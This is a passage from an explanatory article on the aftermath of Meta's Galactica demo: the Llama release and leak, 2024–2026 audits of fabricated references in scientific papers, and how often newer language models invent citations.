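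In January 2023 LeCun wrote of a "Twitter-mediated backlash" that was "fueled by anti-Meta prejudice". Taylor and Ng also thought that Meta's reputation had hurt Galactica, although Ng considered it reasonable to hold a large company with Meta's record to a higher standard. He pointed out that Stability AI, a much less familiar company, had faced little criticism after releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards. Taylor doubted that RLHF would have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 election. These explanations are plausible, but no one tested them by showing people the same output under different company names. Meta's name was not necessary for a failure of this kind, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, one day after release, because of its toxic output.

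Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, reported that LeCun also called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary", just "well put together". He was largely right about the components, since Google researchers had published the underlying network design in 2017 and OpenAI had used RLHF before. Carpenter replied that putting things together well was what the public cared about, and Taylor later said that the chat format was a big part of ChatGPT's success. LeCun maintained that Galactica had produced less false information than ChatGPT. If ChatGPT was now better, he said, that was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and paying cheap labour to label it. He offered no measurements for the comparison, and OpenAI had already done a good deal of human-feedback training before the launch. But he had identified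 a real drawback of closing the demo, since Taylor's team had wanted this kind of information from users and Meta stopped collecting it after two days.

By then LeCun and Marcus agreed more about the limits of language models than their quarrel suggested, though they still differed over Galactica. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus joked that LeCun had begun to "channel Marcus" after ChatGPT's success, and said he would not disagree with a word of LeCun's recent comments on language models.

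### Llama and the application form

Meta announced its next large language model, Llama, on 24 February 2023. This time it offered no public demo, and researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta AI said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide case by case and would consider people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. It said it was limiting access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

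When someone asked LeCun why there was a form, he blamed Galactica's reception. The last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, he wrote, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would "destroy the fabric of society".

That may explain why Meta did not repeat the experiment, but Meta had already required researchers to apply for access to a model before Galactica. In May 2022, six months earlier, it released its general model OPT-175B only to approved researchers, and Dawn's *Facebook-owner Meta opens access to AI large language model* quoted the same wish to "maintain integrity" and prevent misuse. By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access and Meta had granted it to 668, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). Galactica was the exception, and Meta returned to its earlier practice with Llama. Vice's *Facebook's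 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023) quoted a spokesperson describing the Llama release as "consistent with how we have shared previous large language models".

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for the weights, someone posted a link to download them on the message board 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (2023) reported. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its approach as a balance between "responsibility and openness" and asked GitHub to remove at least one copy on copyright grounds. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The following month, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial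 use.

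## Whether the predicted harm to science came about, 2024 to 2026

### The quarrel of August 2024

In August 2024, on X (formerly Twitter), LeCun accused Black, Booch and Marcus of killing Galactica. Amit Raja Naik described the exchange in a newsletter for Analytics India Magazine. LeCun wrote that, contrary to the critics' predictions, scientific publishing "was not hurt by the availability of LLMs, let alone destroyed". If anything, he thought the models had helped.

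Black answered that LeCun had killed Galactica himself. LeCun had promised papers with relevant references, but when Black tested the model, it "made up realistic looking references". Black doubted that the public would distinguish a demo from a product when it came from Meta with a "slick website" and a lot of hype. He approved of Meta's decision to close the demo and leave the weights available, because this made Galactica a research prototype. He used language models in his own work and wanted more research on them, along with new ethics rules for scientific publishing and safeguards for public trust.

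LeCun left Meta in November 2025, as Landymore reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*. That year he again described Galactica's withdrawal, this time saying that Meta had concluded the world was not ready for the model and that people then greeted ChatGPT like a messiah.

"Destroyed" is too strong a word for what Black forecast. In 2022 he joked about fake reviews of fake papers and fake academics with tenure, as The Decoder reported, but his serious predictions were narrower. He expected false references to slip into real papers and to credit researchers with work they had never done. By 2026 there was evidence on both predictions.

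### Counting invented references

The broadest evidence comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Their software looked up each title in two large indexes of research, then searched Google Scholar for those it had not found. Some real references fail such a search because of a formatting error or an obscure source, so the team measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later increase above that rate as invented references. For example, if 1% of references had failed the search in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would have estimated that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented.

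Their estimates for August 2025 cover three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) and one of published biomedical articles:

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, as a share of all | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
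| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held to the end of the year, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The share is still small, at about one reference in 256 on arXiv.

The link between the rising failure rate and language models is fairly strong, though something other than AI could have contributed. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts used more vocabulary typical of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The timing also fits, since the failure rate began to climb in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024. According to *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, paper mills had been selling articles with made-up citations for decades before that, but the earlier failure rate should already include those.

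Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published a separate audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Their system compared each reference with the record under its identification number in PubMed, an index of medical research. The system then searched four databases for the references that did not match, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The team counted a reference as an ordinary error if the work turned up under another number, and as a fabrication if it turned up nowhere.

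Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reported that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The system used to find these references was wrong in about 9% of its detections. Practical Neurology noted that the team behind the analysis had not measured how many fabrications the system missed, and could not tell whether careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills had caused the fabrications.

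The two audits agree on the trend but not on the number of fabricated references. Topaz's team found 4,046 in just over three years, ThePrint reported, while Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. One likely reason is that Topaz's team looked only at references with a PubMed number. A nonexistent paper has no number of its own, so the audit probably left out most fabricated references. The *Lancet* figures are therefore better evidence of growth than of the total.

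Both audits depended mainly on software, whereas Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did more of the checking by hand in *HalluCitation Matters*. They used software to screen all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three leading conferences on language processing, then looked up the suspicious references in the 2,950 papers it flagged. Papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). Many of the researchers who wrote these papers study language models professionally, so not knowing that models fabricate references is unlikely to explain the errors. Sakai and colleagues warned against assuming that each author had used AI, because some may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

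GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It reported 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1% of the papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but its rate is lower than the one Sakai and colleagues found in 2025.

Other fields have fewer confirmed cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed only 30 invented references, in 14 papers, and called them "relatively rare in absolute terms". But at one conference the number rose from 3 to 17 in a year. One of the 30 had a real title and the right venue, but every author was wrong. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so their method would have missed it.

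### How the references got through

When Greene worried in 2022 about people being fooled, LeCun replied that avoiding this was the "literal job" of academics and journalists. To test how well journals do that job, Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions. Of the invented references, 85.3% remained after peer review and editing. Three to five reviewers had read each of the NeurIPS papers that GPTZero later flagged.

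arXiv's moderators keep out some invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found invented references in them 4.5 times as often as in accepted manuscripts. But the moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past them.

Most of these papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. About two-thirds of the papers that Sakai and colleagues identified had one or two suspicious entries. A reviewer would have to know the cited literature very well, or look up every title, to notice the invented ones. Reviewers in that field also have many papers to read in little time, often on unfamiliar topics.

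The same pattern suggests that ordinary authors account for much of the increase. Simon Greenhill had expected Galactica to help paper mills, and a mill that generated whole articles without checking them would probably produce lists of mostly invented references. Zhao and colleagues found little growth in such lists. The share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references matched nothing rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which some references, but no more than a tenth, were unmatched rose by 3.6 points. This looks more like authors accepting suggested references without looking them up, which is close to what Black predicted.

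He was also right about credit. Names in the invented references in arXiv papers were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match a researcher's profile. When they did match, the researchers had 68.8% more publications than those cited in comparable real references. False citations therefore tend to credit people who are already prominent, as one would expect from next-token prediction, since well-known names appear most often in the training text.

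None of these studies measured how much damage false references do to later research. A false reference leaves a claim without its stated support and wastes the time of anyone who looks for the source, but the paper's own results may still be sound. The errors do show signs of spreading. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent works that other papers already cite, so someone who checks a reference there may take it for real.

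LeCun's claim that publishing had not been hurt was easier to defend in August 2024 than it is now. The steepest rise had only just begun, and none of these audits had come out.

### Writing with AI

Using a language model to write a paper is not harmful in itself. In *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to draft a paragraph of their survey of earlier work. The draft mentioned Galactica's strong results on scientific tasks. They added a sentence saying that Galactica had also invented citations, and told readers which words were their own. They knew the subject well enough to correct the text, which is close to the assisted writing LeCun had in mind.

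AI tools also benefit researchers. Sakai and colleagues credit them with improving translation and grammar for non-native English speakers, which gives these researchers a fairer chance of taking part in international research. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models raised scientists' output, especially among less experienced researchers.

Output alone is a poor measure of benefit to science, as their own data show. Researchers whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable researchers. By 2025 their output had grown by a factor of 1.93 relative to the comparison group's, which closed the gap. This may be a real gain for a junior researcher. But some of the researchers whose output has grown fastest are also publishing references they have not checked, and counting papers does not measure the quality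 of the rest of their work.

### Rules and corrections

In 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. A language model can quickly write a survey of existing papers without any new research. Meta had advertised Galactica as able to write literature reviews, among other things.

Journals have been slower to act on papers they already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged had not been corrected. When a librarian reported suspect references in one article to Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, the company said it was investigating. Its research integrity director called invented references an area it was "actively exploring", according to Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026).

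Topaz and his colleagues want journals to check references automatically when authors submit a paper, and to screen papers they have already published. Sakai and colleagues provide some evidence that this would work. Their software flagged four or more references in 77 papers, and 59 of these contained at least one invented reference. Only about 5% of papers with a single flag contained one, and scanning errors caused many of the false flags. Because flags can be wrong and authors can pick up false entries from other sources, Sakai and colleagues recommend checks before submission and oppose automatic penalties.

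### Whether newer models still invent references

Language models still fabricate citations, but the rate depends heavily on the model, the subject and whether the system can look things up. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 35 of its 176 citations, or 19.9%. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Depression is by far the most studied of the three, so this resembles the results of Galactica's own tests, where the model invented more titles for rarely cited work.

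Many of the false citations would have passed a quick check. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent code that links to a publication, for 33 of them, and 21 of these codes led to real but unrelated articles.

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, published in July 2026, tested five systems with questions about a children's operation. Two reviewers looked up every reference the systems gave. All 47 from OpenEvidence, a medical tool that searches published research, were real. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, fabricated 13 of 39, and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 were general mentions of guidelines with no specific publication to check. The samples were small and covered one medical topic, and the general models were old by the time the study appeared, so the results are not a fair measure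 of the best models of late 2026.

OpenEvidence's result fits the way retrieval works, because the system can take a reference from an existing record instead of predicting it word by word. Agarwal and colleagues built a retrieval system for literature reviews. A language model turned a paper's abstract into search terms, a search engine returned candidate papers, and the model ranked them and wrote the review. When the model also worked from a plan specifying which papers to cite in which sentence, it invented 18 to 26% fewer references than simpler methods did.

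A system that relies on retrieval can cite only the papers it finds. In the same study, the best combination of search methods found less than 10% of the papers that the original authors had cited, partly because the searches used only the abstract and because authors choose references in different ways.

A system can also cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists examined an AI-written review of research on how training one limb can strengthen the other. The review had 62 citations, some of them duplicates. The specialists found mis-citations and several sentences with no source, and concluded that the model did not meet the standard for managing references reliably. Zhao and colleagues consider citing a real paper for an unsupported claim more common than inventing a title, and harder to detect. A database lookup can't confirm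 that a source supports a claim, so someone has to read the source and compare the two.

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in published papers were still increasing when their data ended in August 2025, even though models with search had become widely available. A falling error rate per answer could produce more errors in total if many more people were using the models, but the study did not separate these effects.

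### Science that a computer can check

Fabrication matters less in work where errors are easy to catch. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun said that people can run a program or check a proof, whereas other answers more often need a human judge (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

If a proof is written in a formal language, a separate program can check whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The program rejects any proof that relies on a theorem the model made up, however convincing the text sounds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

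LeCun also told Manyika that predicting protein structure was "major progress", but that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. This progress is a benefit of AI to science, but not of models that write papers. He said that however many questions developers train a language model on, there will always be rarer ones where "you get nonsense". This is much closer to what Galactica's critics said in 2022 than to his defence of it at the time.

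Galactica had no checking step of this kind for its articles. Looking up the titles it cited would have caught many of its invented references, but not the wrong dates in Davis's article on the transit of Venus. Checking is a reason to expect more from later systems, but it does not justify having kept a demo that lacked it online.

### If the demo had stayed up

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Meta had left the demo running. Fabricated references still appeared in scientific papers after Meta closed the website. None of these audits traces one to Galactica, whose weights remained available throughout. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the failure rate stayed roughly level until late 2022 and rose fastest about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, when many other models were available to researchers.

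If Galactica had stayed online, the problem might have come sooner, since the model produced text in the form of papers and had Meta's name behind it. Journals might also have started checking references in 2023, or Taylor's team might have got the questions it wanted for training a better version. That version would have depended on Meant's willingness to spend money on a project that, by Taylor's account, was not a priority. The Decoder objected in November 2022 that researchers would simply turn to general models, and this has proved more accurate than either side's forecast about Galactica.
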